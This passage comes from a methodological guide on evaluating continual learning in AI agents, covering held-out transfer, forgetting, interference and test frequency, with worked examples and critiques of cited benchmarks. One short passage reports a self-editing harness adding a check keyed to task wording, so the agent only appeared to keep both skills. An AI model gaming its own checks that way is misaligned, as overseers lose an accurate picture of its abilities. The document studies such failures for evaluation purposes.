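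The average curve still helps someone who runs hundreds of different tasks predict the total result. It is much less useful to a firm with one important job, which needs to know whether its agent is likely to improve sharply in the next hour or make no progress all night. To help such a firm, evaluators should publish the individual curves and the share of runs that reached a useful score by each hour, counting the runs that never reached one in the total.

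## Testing whether learning carries over to unseen tasks

A firm that moves its assistant from one client to another needs to know how much of what the assistant learned from the first client still helps with the second. An evaluator measures this with a *held-out test*, a set of tasks whose content, feedback and scores never reach the system while it adapts. These tasks can be almost the same as the practised ones or very different, and the meaning of a good score depends on how similar they are.

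### A ladder of tests

The table lists five tests, roughly in order of how far their tasks are from the ones the system practised. The example is an assistant that has practised on client A's invoices.

| Test | Example | What an improvement shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated task | An invoice it has already processed | It kept something useful | Whether it remembers a method or just the answer |
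| New task, same environment | An unseen invoice from client A | It learned something general about client A's invoices | Whether this helps with any other client |
| Same skill, new environment | An invoice from client B | It learned something about invoices that doesn't depend on client A | Whether it can handle harder invoices |
| Harder version | An invoice in three currencies with a disputed charge | It can extend or combine what it learned | Which part of its experience helped |
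| Different skill, same procedure | Checking expense claims against receipts, as it once checked invoices against orders | It can use the procedure outside the original job | Whether it helps with work that needs other procedures |

The repeated task shows whether the system retains anything at all, but it isn't held out, because the system has seen it before. A *familiar test* uses new tasks from the environment where the system practised, and a *fresh test* uses the same skill in a new environment. If a system improves on the familiar test but not the fresh one, its learning is *local adaptation*, meaning that it works only where the system practised.

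*SkillLearnBench* (2026) tests one of the easier forms of transfer. An agent writes one skill file for each of 20 tasks, and the researchers test the file on versions of the task with different data, numbers or wording. A good score rules out a memorised answer, but every version has the same structure. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) tests a harder form, in which an agent completes two basic tasks and then attempts an advanced task related to both. For comparison, the researchers also give the advanced task to an agent that hasn't practised.

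The tests don't always get harder in this order. *CLIN* (2023) describes an early learning agent from the Allen Institute for AI that did tasks in a virtual world, such as growing a plant. Its earlier experience raised its score by 4 points in new environments and by 13 on new tasks, before it had practised on either. Practice then added 17 points in the new environments and 7 on the new tasks. The total gains were almost the same, 21 and 20 points, but most of the gain in the new environments came from practising in them.

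### How to run the test

The evaluator should split the tasks by environment as well as by question. In Continual Learning Bench's database task, for example, an evaluator could hold out ten of the 40 questions at random. But the agent would learn the column names while practicing on the other 30, so the held-out questions would be a familiar test. A fresh test needs a different database, with its own tables and abbreviations, which the evaluator has to set aside before practice begins.

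After practice, the evaluator runs every test task from the same frozen checkpoint. Held-out material can still reach the system. A background process may review the test sessions and add what it finds to the agent's memory, or the agent may find the answers on the web. And if a developer sees a low held-out score and rewrites the agent's instructions, the next score reflects what the developer learned from the test. Even a well-protected test becomes less reliable with repeated use.

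Finally, the evaluator runs the unadapted system on the same tasks, with the same tools, reasoning effort and number of attempts, to get a baseline for measuring the gain.

### A transferred score without a baseline

*EVOLVEMEM* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows why readers should look for the baseline first. It describes a memory system for AI agents that searches records of long conversations to answer questions about them. After each round of questions, a language model reads the mistakes and proposes new search settings. The paper reports that seven rounds raised the score on the LoCoMo benchmark from 30.5% to 54.3%. With the tuned settings unchanged, the system also scored 54.3% on a second benchmark, MemBench, and the paper describes this transfer as "positive rather than catastrophic".

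Checking this requires the untuned settings' score on MemBench, but the results table leaves that entry blank. The tuned settings score 54.3%, which would be a gain of about 14 points if the untuned score were 40%, or a loss of about 6 if it were 60%. Elsewhere in the paper, two ordinary memory systems using the same model, GPT-4o, score 57.1% on MemBench. They can't replace the missing baseline because they differ from EvolveMem in more than the tuning, but they show that 54.3% isn't an unusually good score.

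Liu and colleagues used only 28 MemBench samples, so a single answer changes the score by 3.6 points. Fifteen correct answers would give 53.6% and sixteen would give 57.1%, so the reported 54.3% can't come from marking 28 answers right or wrong once. It may be an average of several runs, but readers need to know whether it is.

The system also tunes itself on the questions used to score it, with access to the correct answers. Its rise from 30.5% to 54.3% on LoCoMo and the 79.2% it reached after further tuning on MemBench are therefore not held-out results. However, the tuning on MemBench also raised the LoCoMo score from 54.3% to 59.3%. This gain is measured against a baseline, so it is better evidence of transfer than the score that Liu and colleagues emphasise.

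### The transfer ratio

Once an evaluator has gains on both a familiar and a fresh test, one number can summarise how much of the learning carried over:

transfer ratio = gain on the fresh test / gain on the familiar test.

In the earlier invoice example, System Y gained 30 points on invoices from the client it had practised on and 4 points on invoices from a new client. Its transfer ratio is 4 / 30 = 0.13, so about an eighth of the improvement carried over. System X gained 3 points on both, so its ratio is 1. A negative ratio usually means that practice improved performance in the familiar environment but worsened it in the new one.

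A ratio of 1 doesn't make X a good learner, because the ratio doesn't measure how much a system learned. The ratio is also unreliable when the familiar gain is close to zero. If each of X's scores comes from a separate set of 100 invoices, its familiar gain of 3 points has a standard error of about 6 points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere between −9 and +15. If the measured familiar gain were 1 point, the ratio would be 3. If it were −1 point, the ratio would be −3, and if it were zero, the ratio would be undefined.

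Y's ratio is steadier because its denominator is large. If we count only the error in the fresh gain, the ratio lies between about −0.3 and 0.6. This range is wide, but it still supports the conclusion that much of what Y learned was local.

The ratio can also hide losses. A system that loses 4 points on the familiar test and 2 on the fresh one has a ratio of 0.5, the same as a system that gains 20 and 10. Evaluators should always publish both gains with their margins of error, and calculate the ratio only if the familiar gain is clearly above zero.

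### Tasks that share a procedure

If a system doesn't improve on a held-out test, the practice tasks may have contained nothing useful for the test. To address this, *EvoAgentBench* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, July 2026) links every test task to at least one training task that needs the same procedure.

Three models first attempted tasks in web research, programming puzzles, software repair and professional work. A language model compared the successful and failed attempts and wrote down the reusable procedures and when each applies. Three language-model judges then decided which descriptions referred to the same procedure, and experts settled any case where the judges didn't all agree to merge. This reduced 7,326 descriptions to 170 procedures. The final benchmark has 528 training tasks and 267 test tasks.

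Gao and colleagues compared three automatic ways of learning from the training tasks. Memento retrieves the most similar past case, ReasoningBank retrieves lessons written in general terms, and GEPA improves a single prompt that the agent uses for every task. A fourth condition gave the agent skills based on the curated procedures, already matched to the test task. The researchers ran each condition in 24 settings, covering three models, two harnesses and four domains. The table shows the average gain in percentage points over the same agent without learned material.

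| Method | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-397B | Gemma-4-31B | Settings with a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated procedures | +7.5 | +10.5 | +5.8 | 0 of 24 |
| GEPA | +1.2 | +3.5 | +5.7 | 4 of 24 |
| ReasoningBank | +3.6 | +2.4 | +0.4 | 6 of 24 |
| Memento | −2.4 | +1.5 | −0.7 | 7 of 24 |

The curated procedures came from attempts by Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek models but helped Qwen and Gemma models, so they carried over between model families. No automatic method improved scores in every setting. The worst result was for Memento on software repair, where one agent's score fell from 45.8% to 9.5%.

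Many of the smaller losses may be due to chance, because most scores have a standard error of 3 to 6 points. A loss of 0.6 points is therefore no evidence of harm, though Memento's fall of 36 points is. Gao and colleagues argue that noise can't explain the gap between the curated procedures and the automatic methods, because all conditions used the same tasks and tools. That rules out differences in difficulty, but the scores could still vary randomly. However, 24 gains out of 24 would be very unlikely if the curated procedures had no effect.

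The benchmark separates training and test tasks more strictly than it separates their environments. The splitting rule allows a test bug to come from the same software project as a training bug, so some of the gains could reflect knowledge of the project. The researchers also favoured test tasks on which the models had room to improve, so a random selection might show smaller gains.

### Poor lessons or poor retrieval

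An agent can fail to benefit from experience because it wrote a poor lesson, didn't retrieve the right lesson, or retrieved it and didn't follow it. The curated procedures succeeded, so the training tasks probably had something to teach. But that success doesn't show which of these problems held back the automatic methods, because the curated condition had two advantages. Its lessons drew on correct answers and on attempts by several models, and the researchers' labels determined which lessons the agent received for each test task.

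An evaluator can separate the effect of the lessons from the effect of the retrieval method by testing each source of lessons with each method. In a hypothetical example, the agent scores 40 without any lessons.

| | Agent's own retrieval | Right lesson supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own lessons | 41 | 52 |
| Curated lessons | 42 | 54 |

Supplying the right lesson adds 11 points even when the agent wrote that lesson, while replacing the agent's lessons with curated ones adds only 1 or 2. This agent writes good lessons but can't find them when it needs them. If the score had stayed near 40 in all four cases, the evaluator would check the transcripts to see whether the agent followed the lessons. Some agents mostly ignore their own files, as GPT-5.6 Luna did in chess.

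*VibeMemBench* (2026) uses a partial version of this design for coding agents. In one test, the agent receives past experience that the researchers have verified as useful. In another, an existing memory system chooses what to supply. If the agent improves only in the first test, its memory system has a problem. The control fills the same amount of context with other text, so prompt length doesn't affect the comparison.

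Whether a lesson helps or harms can depend on when the agent retrieves it. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) reports that the same repair rule could improve performance when the agent retrieved it only for the kind of task it came from, but caused losses when the agent retrieved it for every task.

### Games with invented rules

A model may do well in a new environment because it already knew the rules from training. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with 20 text games whose hidden rules are new or contrary to common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to a promotion and hard work does not. The agent plays each game five or ten times and can carry its experience forward.

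In ten of the games, the characters, objects or layout change with each playthrough, but the rule stays the same. Li and colleagues also made versions of these games in which nothing changes, so an agent could succeed by repeating the actions that worked before. They measured learning as the slope of a straight line fitted to the scores, in points per playthrough. The last column of the table is the second slope divided by the first. The first seven models in the table used OpenCode, an open-source coding harness.

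| Model | Nothing changes | Details change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.50 | 2.76 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.49 | 2.34 | 0.52 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.72 | 1.78 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 4.30 | 3.77 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 2.51 | 2.71 | 1.08 |

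Sonnet 5 learned fastest when games were repeated unchanged but was among the slowest when the details changed. Qwen 3.8 Max went from last to first among the seven models in OpenCode. An evaluator who used only repeated games would have ranked the models almost in reverse. This may be because the models used earlier experience differently. In the transcripts of a game about pleasing a boss, Opus 5 applied a rule from earlier bosses to a new one, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from the beginning. Other transcripts show some agents choosing the same menu position even after the menu had changed.

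These ratios aren't quite transfer ratios, because the changing games serve as both practice and test. They also come from only three trials per game, so the values above 1 may be due to chance.

In the main experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average peak score in OpenCode, 80.1 on the benchmark's normalised scale, and the best human players averaged 84.3. This comparison favours people because the human figure uses the best score among 21 to 30 players in each game, while the agents' peak scores are averaged over three trials.

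### From one research task to the next

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* tests transfer in machine-learning research, where tasks may share methods but rarely have the same answer. It groups tasks into nine families of three to five. In some families, the agent predicts different outcomes from the same data, while in others it receives a new dataset for each task. One agent keeps its session and files from task to task, and an identical agent starts each task afresh. Each has 30 minutes per task and never sees its scores on the hidden test data. The researchers replaced the names of well-known datasets so that a model couldn't recognise one and apply a memorised solution.

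The table shows how much keeping the session changed scores, in points out of 100, excluding the first task in each family. The search score is the best score so far, averaged over the 30 minutes and counted as zero until the first valid solution.

| Model | Final score without memory | Gain, final score | Gain, first solution | Gain, search score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | −0.8 | −1.0 | +6.1 |
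| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | −0.9 | +1.3 | +7.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +0.4 | +1.8 | +21.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +0.2 | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.6 | +7.0 | +20.9 |

All five agents had a higher search score with memory, but only Sonnet 4.6 had a substantially better final result. After a quarter of the time, the agents with memory led by an average of 24.0 points, but by the deadline the lead shrank to 1.2 points.

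Much of the gain in search score came from starting sooner. Kimi K3 reached its first valid solution 9.2 minutes earlier with memory. If that solution scored about 70, having it for an extra 9.2 minutes out of 30 would add about 21 points to the search score, which is Kimi's whole gain. When the researchers started the clock at the first valid solution and subtracted its score, memory no longer gave any agent an advantage. There is therefore no sign that experience made the agents better at improving a solution once they had one.

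Most of these results come from a single pair of runs. The researchers repeated the comparison three times for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its gains in search score varied by up to 7.14 points. They consider this variation small, but it is larger than the average gain of either Sol or GPT-5.4. The gains of about 21 points for Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6 are much more convincing.

### Why the results differ

The amount of learning that carried over differed between these experiments, partly because some used more closely related tasks than others. *AgentCL* tests the effect of relatedness directly by comparing task sequences built so that later tasks can reuse earlier solutions, evidence or workflows with sequences that have no such guarantee. The tasks cover coding, research and language understanding. The difference between good and poor memory designs was much clearer on the sequences built for reuse.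 On the other sequences and on held-out tasks, memory often brought little gain and sometimes lowered performance.

The website Wizwand lists *AgentCL* accuracies of 66.7% for a coding sequence with reusable parts and 44.5% for one without. The 22-point gap can't be attributed to learning, because the tasks may differ in difficulty and the site lists no scores without memory. On held-out coding tasks, accuracy is 71.7% after practice on the first kind of sequence and 70.8% after practice on the second. If the same agent produced both scores, practice with reusable parts gave it almost no extra benefit on new tasks.

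Learning may not carry over fully even when tasks are related. In *Learn2Play Bench*, several models learned about half as fast when the game changed between playthroughs as when it stayed the same, although every playthrough followed the same rule. Unrelated experience can also appear to help. In one experiment, *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* gave agents written lessons from earlier tasks in the same family, lessons from an unrelated family, or no lessons. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gained about as much in the end from the unrelated lessons as from the related ones. Without the unrelated lessons as a control, a reader would have credited the whole gain to relevant experience.

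Model strength seems to have opposite effects on the research tasks and in the changing games. The strongest models gained least on the research tasks, while Li and colleagues found that weaker models tended to lose more of their learning speed in the games. A likely explanation is that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had little left to gain on the research tasks, where they scored about 80 without any memory, whereas no model can know an invented rule before it plays. A higher starting score doesn't always mean a smaller gain, though. In EvoAgentBench, the larger Qwen model started about 12 points above the smaller one and still gained more from the curated procedures.

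The evidence on memory design mostly favours simple methods. Asawa and colleagues found that keeping the full history beat dedicated memory systems, and Li and colleagues found the same with Kimi K3. With Opus 5, however, EvoTest, which rewrites the agent's instructions after each game, averaged 51.3, compared with 48.2 for the full history. Summaries can also preserve mistakes: after one combination failed in a game about making gems, EvoTest's instructions were to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. An agent with the full history could have checked the original evidence.

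*ContinualSkillBench* compared the two approaches more directly, using two models in law, finance and healthcare. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents averaged 0.469 when they were reset before every task, 0.585 when they kept the history and feedback, and 0.582 when they also maintained a library of skills. The skill library usually did at least as well on tasks that needed an exact answer, while the history alone was usually better on open-ended ones. Simply retrieving past attempts may be worse than either, as the researchers said in a discussion of the paper that it did worse than keeping the full history in their preliminary results.

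Some of the improvement may come from learning the grading requirements. In healthcare, GPT-5.3-Codex's score on exact-answer questions rose from 0.321 to 0.857 both with and without the skill library. Exact grading can reject a correct answer in the wrong format, and an agent can learn the format from feedback without learning any medicine. The benchmark measures gains only on the task sequence the agent learns from, not on held-out tasks, so its near-tie does not show whether a skill library, which is supposed to store general procedures, would do better than a long history in a new environment.

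## Re-testing the skills that were not being practised

Practice on one kind of task can make an agent worse at others, and the loss may not show in an average score. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, an agent first practised requests with missing information, where it had to ask the user a question, and then complete requests, where it had to act straight away. Three learning methods raised its average score by almost the same amount, but in different ways. The table shows the change from the starting score in percentage points.

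| Method | Missing information | Complete requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | +4.5 | +4.5 | +4.5 |
| GEPA | +2.5 | +6.5 | +4.5 |
| Meta-Harness | +11.5 | −2.0 | +4.8 |

Meta-Harness has the highest average, but all of its improvement is on one kind of request. An average also depends on which tasks it includes. In *EvoLink-Bench* (2026), one agent's overall gain of 3.46 points became a loss of 1.68 points when the researchers excluded one group of tasks.

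### Testing every skill at every checkpoint

To find such losses, an evaluator has to fill in the whole score table from the first section, including skills that the system hasn't practised yet. A system can get worse at a kind of task before it first encounters it, so leaving these scores out would save money but could miss some losses.

The test tasks should also stay the same across checkpoints, as they do in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026). If the tasks changed, the score might drop just because the new ones were harder.

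Chen and colleagues summarise the table with four measures. B is the starting score on a skill, and a skill's block is its practice period.

- **Within-block plasticity** = score at the end of the skill's block − B
- **Interference** = average of max(0, B − score) over the checkpoints before the skill's block begins
- **Forgetting** = max(0, score at the end of the skill's block − score at the end of the sequence)
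- **Final advantage** = score at the end of the sequence − B

The invented office assistant practised invoices first and scheduling second. Its invoice scores were 70, 88 and 80, so its plasticity was 18, its forgetting 8 and its final advantage 10. Its scheduling scores were 40, 28 and 61, so its interference was 12, and its plasticity and final advantage were both 21. The final advantage doesn't show the interference, because scheduling recovered once the assistant practised it. But a user who needed a meeting arranged during the invoice period would have noticed the drop.

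The assistant's score on letters fell from 90 to 84, and none of the first three measures includes this loss because the assistant never practised letters. Every skill in Chen and colleagues' sequences gets a block, so their study can't show what happens to skills without one. An evaluator should also test some unpractised skills and report the change from the starting score.

### Backward and forward transfer

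These measures adapt older ones from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, who trained image classifiers on 20 tasks in a row. If R[i,j] is the accuracy on task j after training on task i, and there are T tasks, then

backward transfer = average of (R[T,i] − R[i,i]) over tasks 1 to T − 1,

forward transfer = average of (R[i−1,i] − bᵢ) over tasks 2 to T,

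where bᵢ is the accuracy of the untrained network on task i. For the office assistant, backward transfer is 80 − 88 = −8. If its score as delivered takes the place of bᵢ, forward transfer is 28 − 40 = −12.

Forgetting is backward transfer with the sign reversed and any improvement counted as zero. Interference treats forward transfer the same way, but averages over all the checkpoints before practice instead of using only the last. Counting improvements as zero prevents a gain on one skill from cancelling a loss on another. It also makes random variation look like loss, because random gains no longer offset random losses. Evaluators should therefore publish the signed changes as well.

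Chen and colleagues also average over all the skills in a sequence, although the last skill can't show forgetting and the first can't show interference. The assistant lost 8 points on the only skill it could have forgotten, but its average forgetting over two skills is 4 points.

The term "forward transfer" can refer to different quantities. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a model's improvement on a task while it trains on that task. By that definition, the assistant's forward transfer on scheduling is 61 − 28 = +33, although Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's formula gives −12. The +33 is higher than the plasticity of 21 because it includes recovering the 12 points lost to interference.

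### Four sequences and three ways of learning

Chen and colleagues used Gemini 3.6 Flash and never changed its weights, so the agent could store what it learned only in its harness. They tested three methods, two of which, ReasoningBank and GEPA, also appeared in EvoAgentBench. In this study, ReasoningBank retrieved only the lesson whose original request was most similar to the new one. GEPA rewrote a strategy section in the shared system prompt. The third method, Meta-Harness, could edit the prompt, memory, skill files and control code, and kept an edit only if it improved the score on validation tasks from the current block.

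Each block had 50 practice tasks. The agent found out whether it had succeeded on each task but was not told when a new block began. At the start and after every block, the researchers tested a frozen copy of the agent on every skill in the sequence, with eight attempts at each test item. Each skill had 50 test items, except the science experiments, which had 90. The table shows the average final advantage in percentage points.

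| What changes | Blocks, in order | ReasoningBank | GEPA | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Databases on Formula 1, a coding community and thrombosis | +0.3 | −1.7 | −1.5 |
| Workflow | Requests with missing information; complete requests | +4.5 | +4.5 | +4.8 |
| Domain | Simulated science experiments; complete requests; Formula 1 database | +2.6 | +6.2 | +1.6 |
| All three (compound) | Coding database; Formula 1 database; missing information; complete requests | +2.8 | +5.8 | +0.8 |
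| Average | | +2.5 | +3.7 | +1.4 |

The topic results are consistent with no change. Each score is based on 400 attempts, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of up to 3.5 points, and the average difference across three skills has a standard error of up to 2 points. Even the unmodified agent scored 79.2% on complete requests in one sequence and 77.1% in another. These standard errors include only the variation in testing. A second run through the same practice tasks might produce a different prompt and different scores.

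The other measures show how each method reached its average.

| Average over the four sequences | ReasoningBank | GEPA | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-block plasticity | 3.3 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| Interference plus forgetting | 1.9 | 4.3 | 2.1 |

GEPA learned the most during practice but also lost the most on skills it was not practising. Meta-Harness lost just 0.3 and 0.5 points in the topic and workflow sequences, but only because it rejected at least half of the proposed edits. When Chen and colleagues made it accept the best available edit at every checkpoint, the losses rose to 3.1 and 5.5 points. Low forgetting is therefore good only when plasticity is high, since an agent can also avoid forgetting by not learning.

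When the four skills of the compound sequence were shuffled together, GEPA's final advantage fell from +5.8 to +0.9, so presenting skills in separate blocks was not the only cause of its difficulties. Only the overall advantages can be compared, because no skill in a shuffled sequence has a period before or after practice, which leaves interference and forgetting undefined.

### Learning to ask questions, then learning not to

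GEPA had the largest loss in the study, which occurred in the workflow sequence on requests with missing information. For example, a user might ask the agent to book a flight without giving the date.

| Checkpoint | Accuracy | Attempts in which the agent asked for the missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 53.8% | about 4–6% |
| After practising these requests | 69.3% | 29.8% |
| After practising complete requests | 56.3% | 11.2% |

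Plasticity was 69.3 − 53.8 = 15.5 points and forgetting was 69.3 − 56.3 = 13.0 points, which leaves a final advantage of 2.5 points. The agent lost 84% of its gain. The fall is almost four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance in the testing.

At first, the agent usually called a tool without having the information it needed. During the first block, GEPA rewrote the prompt to discourage this. In the second block, every request was complete and unnecessary questions counted against the agent, so GEPA rewrote the same prompt to make the agent act immediately. A rule to ask only when information is missing would work for both skills, but nothing in the second block penalised an agent that never asked.

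A shared prompt can also lower scores on skills that the agent hasn't practised yet. After the first two blocks of the compound sequence, GEPA's prompt was full of instructions for exploring databases. The agent then used lookup tools when it should have asked the user a question, and its score on requests with missing information fell 6.8 points below its starting value. After practice on these requests, the score was 14.0 points above its starting value, so an evaluator who waited until then to re-test the skill would have missed the interference.

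Chen and colleagues link forgetting to how much text about each skill remains in the prompt. In the topic sequence, the Formula 1 rules shrank from 100% of GEPA's strategy text to 75% and then 40%, while the skill's advantage fell from +7.5 points to +3.5 and then −2.0. But the share of text can't be the whole explanation. In the compound sequence, the rules for the coding database shrank from 100% to 15%, yet that skill kept 6.0 of its 7.0 points. The content of the remaining text probably matters more than its length.

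Other studies have found large losses from rewriting one prompt for successive tasks. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From a Prompt to Repertoires*, report that a standard method lost 25.1 points on financial questions after moving on to biology. Their measure of stability covers only the skills practised earlier, so it leaves out any interference with later ones.

### When the agent retrieves the wrong memory

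ReasoningBank doesn't edit the prompt, so a new lesson doesn't overwrite an old one. It had no measurable forgetting in the domain sequence, because requests about databases look very different from requests about science experiments. Once a skill had its own memories, the agent never retrieved a memory from another domain.

Before then, every memory the agent retrieved came from a different skill, because the method always retrieves the closest match, however poor. After the two database blocks in the compound sequence, the agent retrieved a database lesson for each request with missing information. Its score on those requests fell as much as 3.2 points below its starting level.

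The method also confuses skills whose requests look alike. Chen and colleagues measured similarity on a scale where 1 means two requests are essentially identical to the retrieval system. Requests with missing information had an average similarity of 0.837 to their closest match of the same kind and 0.840 to the closest complete request, so no similarity threshold could separate the two kinds. By the end of the workflow sequence, the method retrieved a lesson from the complete requests in 52% of tests with missing information, and accuracy had fallen by 8.0 points from its level after practice.

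The agent retrieved the wrong kind of lesson just as often at the end of the compound sequence, but its accuracy there fell by only 1.2 points. The share of wrong memories can therefore help explain a loss, but evaluators can't use it to estimate the size of the loss.

### Skills that the harness blocks

A score of zero doesn't always mean that the agent has lost the ability. *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?* (Zhao, Zhang and Li, 2026) tests two methods that rewrite a coding agent's harness, first for one kind of software task and then for another. With one of them, Meta-Harness, the agent's success rate on 50 bug-fixing tasks rose from 82% to 94%, then fell to 32% after the agent practised adding features. When it practised writing tests instead, the score fell almost to zero.

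The second collapse happened because the new harness rejected any change outside the test files, and an agent can't fix a bug without changing other files. When the researchers added this rule to a harness that scored 96% on bug fixing, the score fell to zero. The model could presumably still fix bugs, but the rule blocked it from submitting the fixes.

These scores come from tasks the agent practised, so 94% probably overstates how well it would fix new bugs. The fall to 32% is still serious, because that score is 50 points below the agent's score before any learning. Evaluators should compare the final score with both the starting score and the peak, to distinguish an agent that has lost its gains from one that is now worse than when it started.

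The wording of the tasks can hide this kind of forgetting. All the test-writing tasks originally used the same sentence structure. Meta-Harness added a check that required test files when a task used that wording and accepted ordinary code otherwise. The agent seemed able to keep both skills, but only while the wording stayed the same. Zhao and colleagues no longer saw such checks after they paraphrased the tasks.

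Re-tests of systems that change their weights should also distinguish what a user gets from what the model still contains. Kim and colleagues found that language models often failed earlier tasks when they used their own output layer, as they would for a user, but a newly trained output layer recovered most of the information from the same model.

### How often to test

Chen and colleagues' forgetting measure compares only the end of a skill's block with the end of the sequence, so it misses any loss that is recovered in between. *SEAGym* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports such a loss in an agent that rewrote its harness while working through the same 80 tasks five times. The agent could solve 34 of the tasks at the start, 6 after the fourth round and 43 at the end. A faulty edit had broken the way the harness assembled messages, and the last round of edits repaired it. An evaluator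 who tested only at the start and end would have reported a gain of nine tasks, and one who stopped after the fourth round would have reported a loss of 28.

De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) found a similar problem in image classifiers. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, they tested networks after every training update instead of only at the end of each task. Accuracy on earlier tasks dropped sharply when a new task began and then partly recovered, a pattern they called the *stability gap*. In one experiment with 20 tasks, the lowest accuracy reached on each earlier task averaged 0.5% when they tested after every update and 3.6% when they tested after every 1,000. Tests at the end of each task gave a final average accuracy of 32.9%. Those networks changed their weights at every update, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about agents that edit files, but infrequent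 tests can miss temporary losses in either.

Frequent testing requires many attempts. One checkpoint in Chen and colleagues' compound sequence takes 4 × 50 × 8 = 1,600 attempts, so testing an agent at five checkpoints over 200 practice tasks takes 8,000. Testing after every practice task would take more than 320,000.

The evaluator can reduce the amount of testing by running the full test only between blocks and a small one after each update. Ten tasks per skill would probably reveal a collapse like the one in *SEAGym*, but not a loss of 13 points. The evaluator should also save the state after every update, which takes little storage when the state consists of text files. If a score falls between two full tests, the evaluator can test the saved state from halfway between them and keep halving the interval. With 50 updates, about six tests would find the update responsible, provided that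 the loss was sudden and lasted.

With more checkpoints, forgetting can be measured from more than one starting point. *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (2026) measures it from the highest score so far instead of the score at the end of practice. In Chen and colleagues' domain sequence, GEPA's advantage on the science experiments was +4.7 after practice and +7.5 at the end, so their measure, which starts from the end of practice, gives zero forgetting. The published average implies that the advantage reached about +9.4 in between, a fall of about 1.9 points from the peak. Measuring from the peak can detect losses that the other measure misses, but the highest of several noisy scores is often high partly by luck. Luck could easily explain a fall of 1.9 points, and the bias grows with the number of tests.

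### Losses within a single skill

The score for one skill can also hide losses on individual tasks. The *SEAGym* agent solved nine more tasks overall, having learned to solve 13 and lost the ability to solve 4. The average would be of little use to a firm that relied on one of those four.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) therefore counts changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right. It also estimates how many would happen by luck. On a multiple-choice test with k options, the expected share of questions that go from a lucky right answer to a wrong one is

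(1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after).

With four options and an accuracy of 70% both times, this is 0.3 / 3 × 0.3 = 3% of the questions. Agent tasks rarely have a fixed list of answers, so evaluators need to repeat each task several times to see whether a change is real.

Without such a check, many skills can appear to have been lost. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) trained a model to answer questions by searching for information, and tested 100 saved versions. The last version solved 2,808 tasks, but 4,553 tasks were each solved by at least three versions. This suggests that the model lost many abilities during training, though some of the gap may be due to luck. If every version had an independent 5% chance of solving a task, there would be an 88% chance that at least three of the 100 solved it.

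### Following many paths

A single long sequence also can't show whether a loss is typical. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with EvoPathBench, a set of 1,800 short sequences, or paths, in which agents learn to trade in simulated markets. Each path has five learning episodes, and the researchers test a frozen copy of the agent before the first episode and after every episode. To measure retention, they let an agent practise trading in one kind of market for two episodes, then in three other kinds for one episode each. They compare its scores on the first kind after the second and fifth episodes.

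The table compares two methods that rewrite a skill file with a baseline agent that never learns. Scores are in the benchmark's own units.

| | Baseline | SkillOpt | SkillBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change | −0.08 | −0.72 | +0.86 |
| Paths with a loss | 23.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| Average loss, counting gains as zero | 0.93 | 1.45 | 0.72 |
| Average loss in the worst 10% of paths | 7.46 | 12.67 | 5.80 |

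The baseline learns nothing, but it appears to forget on almost a quarter of the paths because its scores vary from one test to the next. Lin and colleagues therefore subtract its average loss from that of each learning method, which leaves an excess loss of about 0.53 for SkillOpt and none for SkillBoost. Chen and colleagues' measures would benefit from the same correction.

SkillOpt got worse on fewer paths than the baseline did, but its worst losses were much larger. This matters to a company that runs one agent for a long time, because it will get one path and not the average. The worst tenth of paths accounts for about 87% of SkillOpt's total loss and 81% of the baseline's, so much of the concentration of losses that Lin and colleagues emphasise comes from the trading scores themselves.

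EvoPathBench also switches off the stored skill during a test to check whether it affects the score. SkillBoost's score on new tasks fell by 1.24 without its skill file, while SkillOpt's hardly changed. This check is useful before any test of forgetting, because if switching off a skill makes no difference right after practice, a later fall in the score is poor evidence that the agent forgot it.

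In another group of paths, the market's rule changes after three episodes, so the agent ought to abandon what it learned. The researchers test the agent on the new rule after zero, one and two examples. No method improved reliably more than the baseline. An agent that did adapt would probably score worse on a test of the old rule, and a forgetting measure would count this as a loss. Evaluators should therefore remove or correct test items when the rule behind them changes.

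## When practice makes an uneven profile look even

If a system's scores on its weakest skills rise most during use, all its scores may end up close together. The system may have become more evenly capable, or it may have collected answers for each weak skill that work only in the environment where it practised. Scores from that environment can look the same in both cases, so they can mislead an evaluator.

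### How the gaps close

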